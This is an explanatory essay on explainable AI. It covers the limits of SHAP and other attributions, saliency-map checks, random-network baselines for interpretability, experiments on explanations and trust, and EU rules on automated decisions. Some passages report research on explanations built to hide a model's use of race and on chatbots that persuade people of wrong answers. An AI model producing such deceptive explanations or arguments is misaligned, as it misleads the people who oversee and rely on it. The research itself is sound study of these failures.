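With the balanced data, the network scored much worse at the original hospitals and apparently better in Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern fits the asthma case. Removing a misleading cue lowers the score on data that contain the cue, so a developer needs data from somewhere else to tell whether the repair worked. This repair didn't depend on an explanation of the network. The researchers only had to suspect that it was using the hospital as a cue, and comparing pneumonia rates could have led them to suspect that.

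Marks points to a case in which tools for reading a language model's activations helped with the repair itself. A classifier that guessed people's occupations from short biographies had learned to use their gender. Marks and colleagues found and removed the features related to gender, without needing examples labelled by gender. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, but still expects such tools to help when a misleading cue isn't tied to a few words and nobody can collect data without it.

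## Why can an explanation look right and still misdescribe the model?

Suppose a model has a single input, x, and outputs exactly that number, so f(x) = x. Across the population, x averages zero. SHAP divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. With only one input, a person at x = 0 gets the whole gap:

f(0) − average of f = 0 − 0 = 0

A developer who concludes that x doesn't matter for this person is wrong, because raising x by 1 raises the output by 1. A person at x = 3 gets a SHAP value of 3, although the output still rises by 1 for each unit of x. Both SHAP values are correct, but they measure how far each person's x moves the prediction from the average, and the developer wanted to know how sensitive the prediction is to x.

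In the apartment example, a one-bathroom apartment got −$175,000 for bathrooms because the average apartment had 1.5. Someone who mistook this for the effect of adding a bathroom would expect the price to fall, but the formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this reading among the mistakes in published applied papers. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes another example. A study of cancer trials took Shapley values (the quantities that SHAP estimates) near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results, but a value near zero doesn't show that.

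One defence of SHAP is that people shouldn't read its values one at a time. *InstaSHAP* (2025) treats each SHAP value as one point on a curve, and recommends checking whether the values vary across the data before concluding that a model ignores an input. For f(x) = x, the values for the whole population trace the line exactly. This works well for a developer who can explain thousands of predictions, but a loan applicant normally sees only one. If the model is linear, someone who knows the input's average can also recover the slope from a single SHAP value, by dividing it by the input's difference from that average: −$175,000 divided by −0.5 bathrooms is $350,000 per bathroom. This fails at x = 0 in the first example, because both numbers are zero.

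The values also depend on what the method compares a person with. Some versions use a fixed reference, such as every input set to zero. In a linear model described in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), the method gives being male a value of zero under one numerical coding of gender and −10 under another, though only the coding has changed. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that data in tables rarely have a neutral reference point, so the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change an explanation.

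*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can be zero for an input that is relevant to a prediction and non-zero for an irrelevant one, so more computing power wouldn't prevent these errors.

So an explanation can be called faithful only relative to a question. Faithfulness is also separate from plausibility. The asthma graph looked absurd to doctors, but it was an exact part of the pneumonia model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that an explanation can also be perfectly faithful without telling anyone anything. For example, someone could say, "The network priced this apartment at $840,000 because its output was $840,000."

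### A limit on what attributions can reveal

Perhaps a cleverer way of reading the numbers would recover the model's sensitivity. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a large family of methods, no way of reading them can be relied on. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, so Σφⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], where φⱼ is the attribution for input j.
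- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up a separate function of each input, each attribution depends only on that input's own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the model's slope along a straight line from a reference input to the actual input, then multiplies by the distance between them.

The theorem is about what happens to the output when one input moves a little way, up to a distance δ, from its current value. A reader sees only the attribution and has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. Call the chance of correctly answering "rising" the specificity, and the chance of correctly answering "falling" the sensitivity. Each is the worst case over all models that behave that way. Then, however the reader uses the attribution:

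specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A reader who ignores the attribution and says "falling" at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%. That already reaches this limit, so the attribution can't guarantee better results than guessing.

The one-input models f(x) = x and f(x) = −x both get a SHAP value of zero at x = 0, although one rises and the other falls. The value can also change while the behaviour near x = 0 stays the same. If the output of f(x) = x is lowered by 10 for the half of the population furthest from zero, the average output drops by 5, so the SHAP value at x = 0 goes from 0 to 5. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near x and any attribution, some model combines the two. This requires a class of models flexible enough to vary freely away from x, which ordinary neural networks are, and a reference that includes cases outside the neighbourhood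 of x.

A theoretical result from Bilodeau and colleagues partly answers the objection that this is a worst case and that nobody trains networks to fool SHAP. They consider simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random, and show that under certain conditions the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of the curves.

They also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. The tasks were to tell whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain gradient (the model's slope at x) did much better on some of the tabular datasets. Every method was close to guessing on images, but each input there was a single pixel, which is a harsh test.

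Despite the theorem, the gradient is reliable for small enough changes to the input. The theorem may not apply to simple models, because their output can vary with the input only in restricted ways. Anyone who can run a model can also change the input and see how the output changes. One of the paper's results assumes that the output never changes faster than the input. The aim is to detect an output change of more than 1% when the input moves by up to 5%. By the paper's formula, five random trials would detect such a change 92% of the time for one input, with no false alarms. For ten inputs that may matter only in combination, a detection rate just over 90% takes about 20,000 trials.

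*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to separate features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring the group as a unit. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features carry nearly the same information (collinearity). Suppose an apartment's floor space and number of rooms almost always rise together. One fitted model may rely on floor space and an equally accurate one on rooms, so a faithful ranking can change when the developer refits the model.

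### Heat maps of a scrambled network

People tend to judge a heat map of an image by whether it highlights what they would have looked at themselves. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that doesn't rely on this. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and checked whether the heat map changed. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't have been showing it.

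The plain gradient passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer to highlight broad regions. Guided Backpropagation, which traces the slope back through the network and discards negative values, failed because it produced almost the same map however much of the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines the two, also failed. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The pattern of positive and negative values changed almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled many layers, so a viewer could easily have taken the map for a real explanation.

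In a second test, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of their training images but could only guess on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without a trained model.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) later pointed out, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, that the test gives higher scores to maps that change more, so a map of random noise scores extremely well. They also argue that faithful maps should sometimes stay similar. For example, if a network's early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output even when the later layers are randomized, so a faithful map will leave it dark before and after.

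Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with another common check of faithfulness, which blurs parts of an image and measures how much the prediction changes. Guided Backpropagation did clearly better than the plain gradient on the blurring check but worse on the randomisation test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results also depend on the task. When pictures contained two objects and different models had to identify different ones, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each model and passed.

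These criticisms make the test a poor way to rank methods, but they don't justify judging a map by eye. Newer evidence against that practice doesn't involve scrambling anything. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a faint watermark. In a second version, half of each did, and in a third, none did. The AUC of the networks trained on the first version fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer helped predict the animal, which shows that they had learned to use it.

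Five explanation methods highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network, including those trained without any watermarked pictures. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave to that area, while its role as a clue in training explained at most 3%. Heat maps likewise highlighted the planted hospital tags for both faulty and sound networks.

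Clark and colleagues' results also cast doubt on a well-known success from 2019, in which researchers used a heat map as evidence that a network for recognising horses relied on a photographer's watermark. The network may well have done so, but the results suggest that the map would have looked much the same if it hadn't.

### When explanations of the same prediction disagree

A developer who distrusts one explanation method might check whether others agree with it. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanations. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One interviewee described a loan denial where one method showed a bankruptcy pushing the model towards denial and another showed it pushing the model away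 from denial.

Krishna and colleagues then measured how often this happens with six popular methods, which form 15 pairs:

| Data | How far the methods agreed |
|---|---|
| Criminal records (7 inputs) | 10 of 15 pairs ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants |
| News articles | Most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words |
| Photographs, divided into patches | LIME and SHAP agreed closely (rank correlation 0.90) |
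| Photographs, pixel by pixel | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad were unrelated (rank correlation 0.001) |

On the criminal records, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. But the methods in one pair disagreed with those in the other. We would expect this if the first pair measures slope and the second also counts distance from a reference point. For f(x) = x at x = 0, with a reference point of 0, the gradient is 1 and the SHAP value is 0, and both are correct. Some disagreement therefore arises because the methods measure different things, and a developer can resolve it by deciding which of them matters.

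Few practitioners seem to do this. A follow-up survey showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Agreement between explanation methods adds little assurance that they are right, because methods that use the same shortcut can make the same errors. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP and two gradient-based methods to find which features of a sparse autoencoder mattered to a language model's output. In one part of the model, the three methods' scores were correlated with each other (0.42 to 0.80) but matched poorly with what happened when the researchers intervened on the features.

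People can also make explanations misleading on purpose, for example by designing a biased model to look fair when LIME or SHAP explains it.

### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on a network's internal parts has these problems too, even though it examines the computation directly. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested so many spots that some appeared to respond by chance.

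The paper repeats the exercise with the language model BERT, after setting all its weights to random numbers. From the activations for 300 sentences about films, a simple probe could still predict to some extent whether a sentence was positive or negative. A random network transforms its input without erasing it, so traces of words like "awful" can survive. The probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network has learned to compute anything with it.

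Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They scored each feature's written description by whether a language model could use it to identify which words in new text activated the feature. For the largest model, feature descriptions from the trained and random versions scored about equally well.

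Many features in the random networks responded to a single word, so a description such as "responds to the word *bank*" could be accurate. But the score can't show that training produced the feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests something more abstract. The scores separated trained networks from random ones better when the models were small.

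Korznikov and colleagues, whose autoencoders missed most of the known features in artificial data, also tested autoencoders on real language models. They left the language models intact but fixed part of some autoencoders at or near its random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for how easily their features could be described, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. For editing a specific fact in the model, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. A good score on these tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

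*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, provides some evidence on the other side. It also compared a trained language model with a random one. The trained model's autoencoders did only slightly better on automatic descriptions, but clearly better on most tests that used labelled concepts. The choice of test seems to matter a great deal, and comparing with a random network is an easy way to find out which tests are informative.

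*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making such comparisons routine, as a form of null-hypothesis test. A researcher who finds a "sentiment" feature would run the same analysis on 20 randomised copies of the network. If the finding is stronger in the real network than in all 20 copies, the p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. For probes, this test removed some false findings and made others look much smaller. The paper exempts exploratory work, which only has to suggest hypotheses. Barez and colleagues cite other recent calls for claims about a network's internals to be falsifiable and reproducible.

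### Interventions, and models that need no separate explanation

Fitting a trained network better than a random network is a weak test of an explanation, because several incompatible explanations may fit the trained network equally well. One way to choose between them is to intervene, for example by changing the units that supposedly track the number of bathrooms and checking how the predicted price changes.

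Intervening on a network is better evidence than judging whether an explanation looks right, but it can mislead too. Suppose a network calculates the effect of bathrooms on a house's price along two separate routes, and either is enough to produce the right price. A researcher who switches off each route in turn sees no change and may wrongly conclude that neither does anything. Switching off both at once would reveal the error, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which combinations to try. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* makes a similar point, that a deletion with no visible result doesn't prove that no feature carries the effect, because the effect can be spread over many features that each change too little to detect.

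The other reply is to use a model whose explanation is the computation itself. As Rudin pointed out, a perfect explanation of a black box could replace it. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, conclude from the same argument that any post-hoc explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. That is too strong for explanations with a narrow purpose, since a gradient can describe exactly how a model responds to tiny changes in its input. But it is a fair objection to any method meant to describe a whole black box. It doesn't apply to an EBM or a short formula like the apartment one, because there is no separate explanation whose faithfulness needs testing.

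People can still misread an exact formula. Suppose a company estimates the cargo on each truck from two measurements, the weight of the loaded truck and the weight of the same truck when empty:

cargo = loaded weight − empty weight

The formula is perfectly accurate, and the empty weight has a coefficient of −1. The formula uses the empty weight only to remove the truck from the loaded weight, and it would be just as accurate if empty weight and cargo were unrelated. But a manager who saw the coefficient might conclude that heavier trucks carry less cargo and start buying lighter ones. Statisticians call an input like the empty weight a suppressor, and Clark and colleagues note that the best possible model has to use suppressors when they are available. The coefficient correctly describes how the estimate changes if the empty weight rises by a tonne while the loaded weight stays the same.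 On a real truck, an extra tonne of steel would raise both weights and leave the estimate unchanged.

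## Does interpretability give good grounds for trust?

The manager who misread the cargo formula would still be right to trust its estimates, because they are always accurate. People can also trust a model that is often wrong. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) treats trust as a belief that people hold about a system and trustworthiness as a property of the system. A questionnaire can measure trust. To find out whether the system is trustworthy, someone has to compare its outputs with what happened, or learn how it works and judge whether its method makes sense.

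### Do explanations make people trust a model?

Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218). Explainability therefore accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust (0.2 squared). They call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in their text, and "weak" fits the thresholds they give. The studies' results also differed widely, with about 78% of the variation between them beyond what chance would produce. The correlation can't show whether explainability or trust came first, because people who already trust a system may be more inclined to call it clear.

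Experiments are better at showing cause. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding AI-written text to visual explanations raised people's reported trust, apparently by making them feel that they understood the system better. Their ratings measure apparent interpretability, because people can believe they understand a system when they don't.

In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) compared explanations with the simpler step of telling people how each case turned out. In two experiments, 800 and 711 people read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance of a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors that influenced the AI's estimates, either in general or for that couple. Some learned the real outcome after each answer. The researchers measured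 trust by how far people moved toward the AI's estimate, a measure called weight of advice.

The table shows how much each addition increased weight of advice, in standard deviations. The figures are the midpoints of the 95% intervals.

| Addition | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Chart of what matters in general | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Chart of what mattered for this couple | 0.13 | 0.14 |

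Outcomes had a significant effect on trust both times, while only one of the four results for charts was significant. Ahn and colleagues conclude that interpretability did not robustly improve trust. But all four chart results were in the same direction, so the charts probably did raise trust a little. The charts didn't significantly improve people's estimates, and outcomes significantly improved them only in the first experiment.

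Learning the outcomes also had a drawback. When following the AI had made someone's estimate worse, that person followed it less when judging the next couple, even though the AI was more accurate than people on average. One bad result is weak evidence against the model, because whether a couple has a second date depends partly on chance.

People who don't learn whether advice was right may not be able to tell a good adviser from a terrible one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions with a chatbot. On the first four, the chatbot argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the person felt sure of. Among people who learned the correct answer after each question, the chatbot persuaded 67% if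 it had always been right before and 21% if it had always been wrong. Among people who didn't, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

So feedback protected people from the bad chatbot, but it also led most of them to give up a correct answer when a chatbot with a good record was wrong. The chatbot's arguments also had an effect, since only 25% of people switched when an equally reliable assistant stated its answer without arguing for it.

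### Empty and misleading explanations

If explanations raise trust because they inform people, an explanation with no information should not raise it. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a mock-up of a nutrition app. The idea came from an experiment in which a stranger asked to go first at a photocopier. Of the people asked, 60% agreed when the stranger gave no reason, 94% when the stranger said they were in a rush, and 93% when the stranger said, "because I have to make copies".

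Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones about calories and nutrition, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". Two of those who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones.

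The app also recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, while four people in each of the other groups did. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the "empty" explanations claimed that the recommended meal would give the best result, which is informative if true. The groups were also very small, and everyone in them had a background in IT.

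Other results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an experiment in which empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI. But in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found that plausible but bogus explanations made fewer people follow an AI when judging whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Explanations can also make people trust a system less than it deserves. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human.

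A performance test can distinguish useful explanations from empty ones where a trust rating may not. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes earlier work in which people learning to solve chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after receiving explanations they could act on than after receiving empty ones.

Misleading explanations are more worrying because they can be almost perfectly accurate as a copy of the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail. They then asked 41 law students whether they would trust it enough to deploy it. About ten students saw each of four descriptions:

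| What students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and relevant criminal history | 10% |
| Explanation without any of these | 70% |
| Explanation with relevant criminal history only | 88% |

The explanation that persuaded 88% of the students matched the model's output on 98.2% of test cases. This is possible because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race. In the extreme case, if everyone in one neighbourhood were Black and everyone elsewhere were white, a rule based on neighbourhood would give the same outputs as a rule based on race, so comparing outputs could not reveal which one the model uses.

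The same experiment provides some of the best evidence for interpretable models. Almost all the students who read the real rules rejected a model they had good reason to reject.

### Why researchers measure trust and reliance separately

People don't always act on the trust they report. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, reported trust explained only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI's verdicts. People who trusted the AI less used the source documents more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". In that setting, an explanation that raised trust could have led people to check less.

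Trust and reliance can even go in opposite directions. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI, citing its invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily. Social barriers kept them from asking human experts, whom they trusted more. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, people who got no feedback rated the chatbot's deceptiveness differently depending on its record, but they followed the bad chatbot about as often as the good one.

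Raees and Papangelis add that a rise in both trust and reliance may not be an improvement. For example, the loan officer who accepted every output scored well but caught no errors. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) therefore recommends recording whether people accept, reject or verify advice, as well as asking whether they trust it.

### Reasons or results?

One view is that a model is worth trusting only if people can see the reasons for its decisions. Rudin argues for interpretable models because they let people decide whether to trust them, and the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation partly because people need to know how decisions are made to stand up for themselves. Someone who can see the reasons can check the facts that mattered, notice when the model is being used on a case it wasn't built for, and work out who is responsible for a bad decision.

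The opposing view is that a good record in proper tests is enough to justify trust. London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) makes this case for medicine, and the philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a reliable process can justify trust in a black box. Afroogh and colleagues compare black-box models to acetaminophen, a painkiller that doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. Atf and Lewis report that Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues called it "a false hope" to expect current explanation methods to help with decisions about individual patients.

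Rudin and Ghassemi both distrust post-hoc explanations but differ over the remedy. The choice of remedy is hardest when a black box is clearly more accurate than any model people can read. Some critics say that putting interpretability first in such cases would be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reject this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. The charge doesn't apply where the two kinds of model are equally accurate, as on the FICO credit data.

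*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate post-hoc explanation can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. Some experiments do find better accuracy, but people can also become worse at detecting the AI's errors. Helping clinicians justify their decisions is a benefit only if the justification is true.

### A tested model in a new hospital

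Afroogh and colleagues mention models for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that turned out to detect hospital routines instead of the disease. Such a model could still pass its tests. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have sepsis. Doctors order a blood culture for 90 of them, because they already suspect an infection, and for 90 of the other 900 patients. A model that raises an alarm whenever doctors order a culture would find 90% of the sepsis cases, and half of its alarms would be right. Testing it on thousands more patients from the same hospital would give the same result.

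A second hospital with the same rate of sepsis then starts using the model. This hospital orders a culture for every patient, so the model raises an alarm for every patient and is right 10% of the time. A doctor who could read the model's rule would see the problem before using the model on any patient. The strongest argument for understanding a model is that validation covers only the conditions someone has tested. The pneumonia network, for example, did much worse on X-rays from Indiana.

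Defenders of testing can reply that the second hospital should have run its own test. About 5 of the first 50 alarms would be right instead of the expected 25, so staff could see that something was wrong without reading the rule. Reading the rule would also help only a doctor who knew that the two hospitals order cultures differently. In the real sepsis case, according to Afroogh and colleagues, doctors had explanations and still relied too much on the models.

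That reply works well for sepsis, which doctors can usually confirm within days. It works less well for a model that predicts disease ten years ahead, unless the hospital has suitable old records. Ahn and colleagues point out the same limit to outcome feedback. Hospitals also change their routines after a model is tested, and someone who knows that the model depends on culture orders can tell when to test it again.

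The comparison with drugs sets a high standard for testing. A drug trial compares the outcomes of patients who get the drug with those of patients who don't. A test on stored records only checks predictions, and would have favoured the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective.

### A readable model that is wrong

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see the apartment-price formula were usually worse at correcting its biggest mistakes. This challenges the view that interpretability gives good grounds for trust, since understanding a model helps only if people can use that understanding.

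The best reply is that the researchers had found the flaw by reading the formula. The law students also used what they read. They had to accept or reject a whole model, and they already knew that it shouldn't use race. The people pricing apartments had to judge one price at a time and had no such rule to apply. An accuracy test wouldn't have warned the students, because the bail model was right about 83% of the time. Changing each defendant's race and counting how many predictions changed would have exposed the model's use of race, but someone would have had to think of that test.

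If only experts can use a readable model, most other people have to trust the experts' reading of it. They are then much like patients who trust a drug because a regulator has reviewed the trials.

### Verification instead of explanation

Afroogh and colleagues propose to build on that kind of trust. Experts in each field would design standard tests for AI systems, review the results, and issue certificates that record performance under controlled conditions. Audits would then track accuracy in different settings, and other qualified experts could challenge the outputs. Everyone else would rely on systems checked by experts they already trust.

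They consider the objection that experts could check the explanations as well. They answer that approving an unfaithful explanation would only produce "expert-endorsed misinformation". This is a good reason not to certify a false account of a whole black box, but it doesn't rule out explanations with a narrower purpose.

The certificates have the same problem as the second hospital, because controlled conditions may differ from those in which people use the system. Audits could reveal this, but only after the system has begun making mistakes and only if someone learns the outcomes.

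The proposal also sometimes means certifying a system and sometimes means verifying each output. If experts have to verify every output, the system saves them little work unless checking is much quicker than doing the task. If they certify only the system, they know how often it is wrong but not when, so a doctor still has to decide whether to accept its answer for a particular patient. Experiments with clinicians give little reason to assume that experts will notice when an answer is wrong.

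The evidence for abandoning explanations is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper cites a fall in clinicians' accuracy when they used a deliberately biased model with explanations, but their accuracy fell slightly more when they used the biased model without explanations.

Afroogh and colleagues exclude interpretable models from their argument, although they accept that people could prefer simple models that perform adequately. A hospital with such a model could run every test they recommend and also see that the model depends on blood-culture orders.

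## What do laws on explainable AI require?

A loan applicant has no say in which model a lender uses. Several laws therefore give people a right to an explanation of decisions about them, while others require companies to explain a system to the professionals who use it. The laws covered here regulate what people must be told. None explicitly requires a model to be interpretable, and a company can often comply by adding a post-hoc explanation to a black box.

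### A right to the logic behind a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan is a standard example. A company can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their view and contest the decision.

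Article 15(1)(h) requires whoever is responsible for processing the data to give the person, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, along with its significance and likely consequences for them.

Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The GDPR uses that phrase only in Recital 71, part of its preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), some scholars saw a full right to an explanation and others only a limited "right to be informed". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since answered much of the question in two judgments on credit scores.

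The first case began when a lender refused a loan to someone known in the judgment as OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held. SCHUFA gave OQ the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision.

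In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. If the CJEU had ruled that only the lender made a decision, nobody would have had to explain the score, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

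The ruling gives no threshold for drawing strongly on a score. A lender that refuses 95% of applicants with poor scores seems to be covered, but one that treats the score as one of many factors may not be. Applicants can't easily tell which kind of lender they are dealing with. As the law firm Michalsons notes, the Court also sent the case back to Germany for a decision on whether a national exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

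### The refused phone contract

The second case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit standing as too low. CK asked for an explanation, and Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide one. The company challenged the order and lost. But when CK tried to have the ruling enforced, the city of Vienna refused because it thought she had already received enough information. She appealed, and a Vienna court asked the CJEU how much information is enough.

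In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that CK was entitled to know the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The explanation also had to let CK tell which of her data the company had used, and how.

The Court said an explanation might be good enough if it told the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation.

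Suppose a company's score adds points for each year at the same address and subtracts points for late payments. An applicant with one year at the address and three late payments falls below the pass mark. Sending the applicant the formula would not satisfy the Court if the formula were complex. A letter might satisfy it by explaining that the score used the applicant's address history and payment record, and that the applicant would have passed with one late payment instead of three. The letter wouldn't have to reveal how many points the score subtracts for each late payment.

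According to the subtitle of the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge the automated decision". This requires more than making the explanation understandable, since a person could understand it and still have nothing to use in a complaint.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that a company must give the disputed information to the court or data protection authority even if it contains business secrets. The court or authority then weighs the company's interests against the person's. CK could therefore win her case without seeing the algorithm.

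### What the user of a system has to know

The GDPR protects the person whose data a company processes. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also has rules for the people who operate AI systems. It distinguishes a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from a deployer, which uses it professionally. A software company that sells a hiring tool is a provider, and an employer that uses it to sort applications is a deployer.

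The strictest rules are for high-risk systems. Some of these are systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and credit assessment. An AI system can also be high-risk because it is a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, or a safety component of such a product.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider's instructions must give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. When appropriate, they must also report how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

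Interpreting an output takes much less than understanding how the model works. If a sepsis model outputs 0.8, a doctor who knows that about 80% of patients with that score turned out to have sepsis can interpret this, even if the model is a black box. The provider has to describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable", so the article doesn't clearly require it to build any. The duty to disclose what affects accuracy could be quite useful, though. The developers of the pneumonia network would have had to tell hospitals that it did much worse on X-rays from Indiana, which a heat map wouldn't have revealed.

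A provider that does supply explanations may also have to say how to read them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a card to each explanation. If the explanation is that a rejected loan applicant would have been approved with more savings, the card would add that this holds only if the applicant doesn't also open a checking account. For a doctor looking at SHAP values, the card would show whether the predicted risk really rises with age for similar patients. The paper suggests that such cards could help providers meet Article 13, but that will depend heavily on technical standards that European standards bodies are still writing. A provider that follows the finished standards will be presumed to comply.

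Article 14 deals with human oversight. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias
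- interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

This is the only one of these duties that mentions overreliance by name, but it just requires awareness of it. It doesn't limit the share of wrong outputs that people may accept, or require anyone to measure that share. Someone who understands automation bias could still accept most of a system's mistakes.

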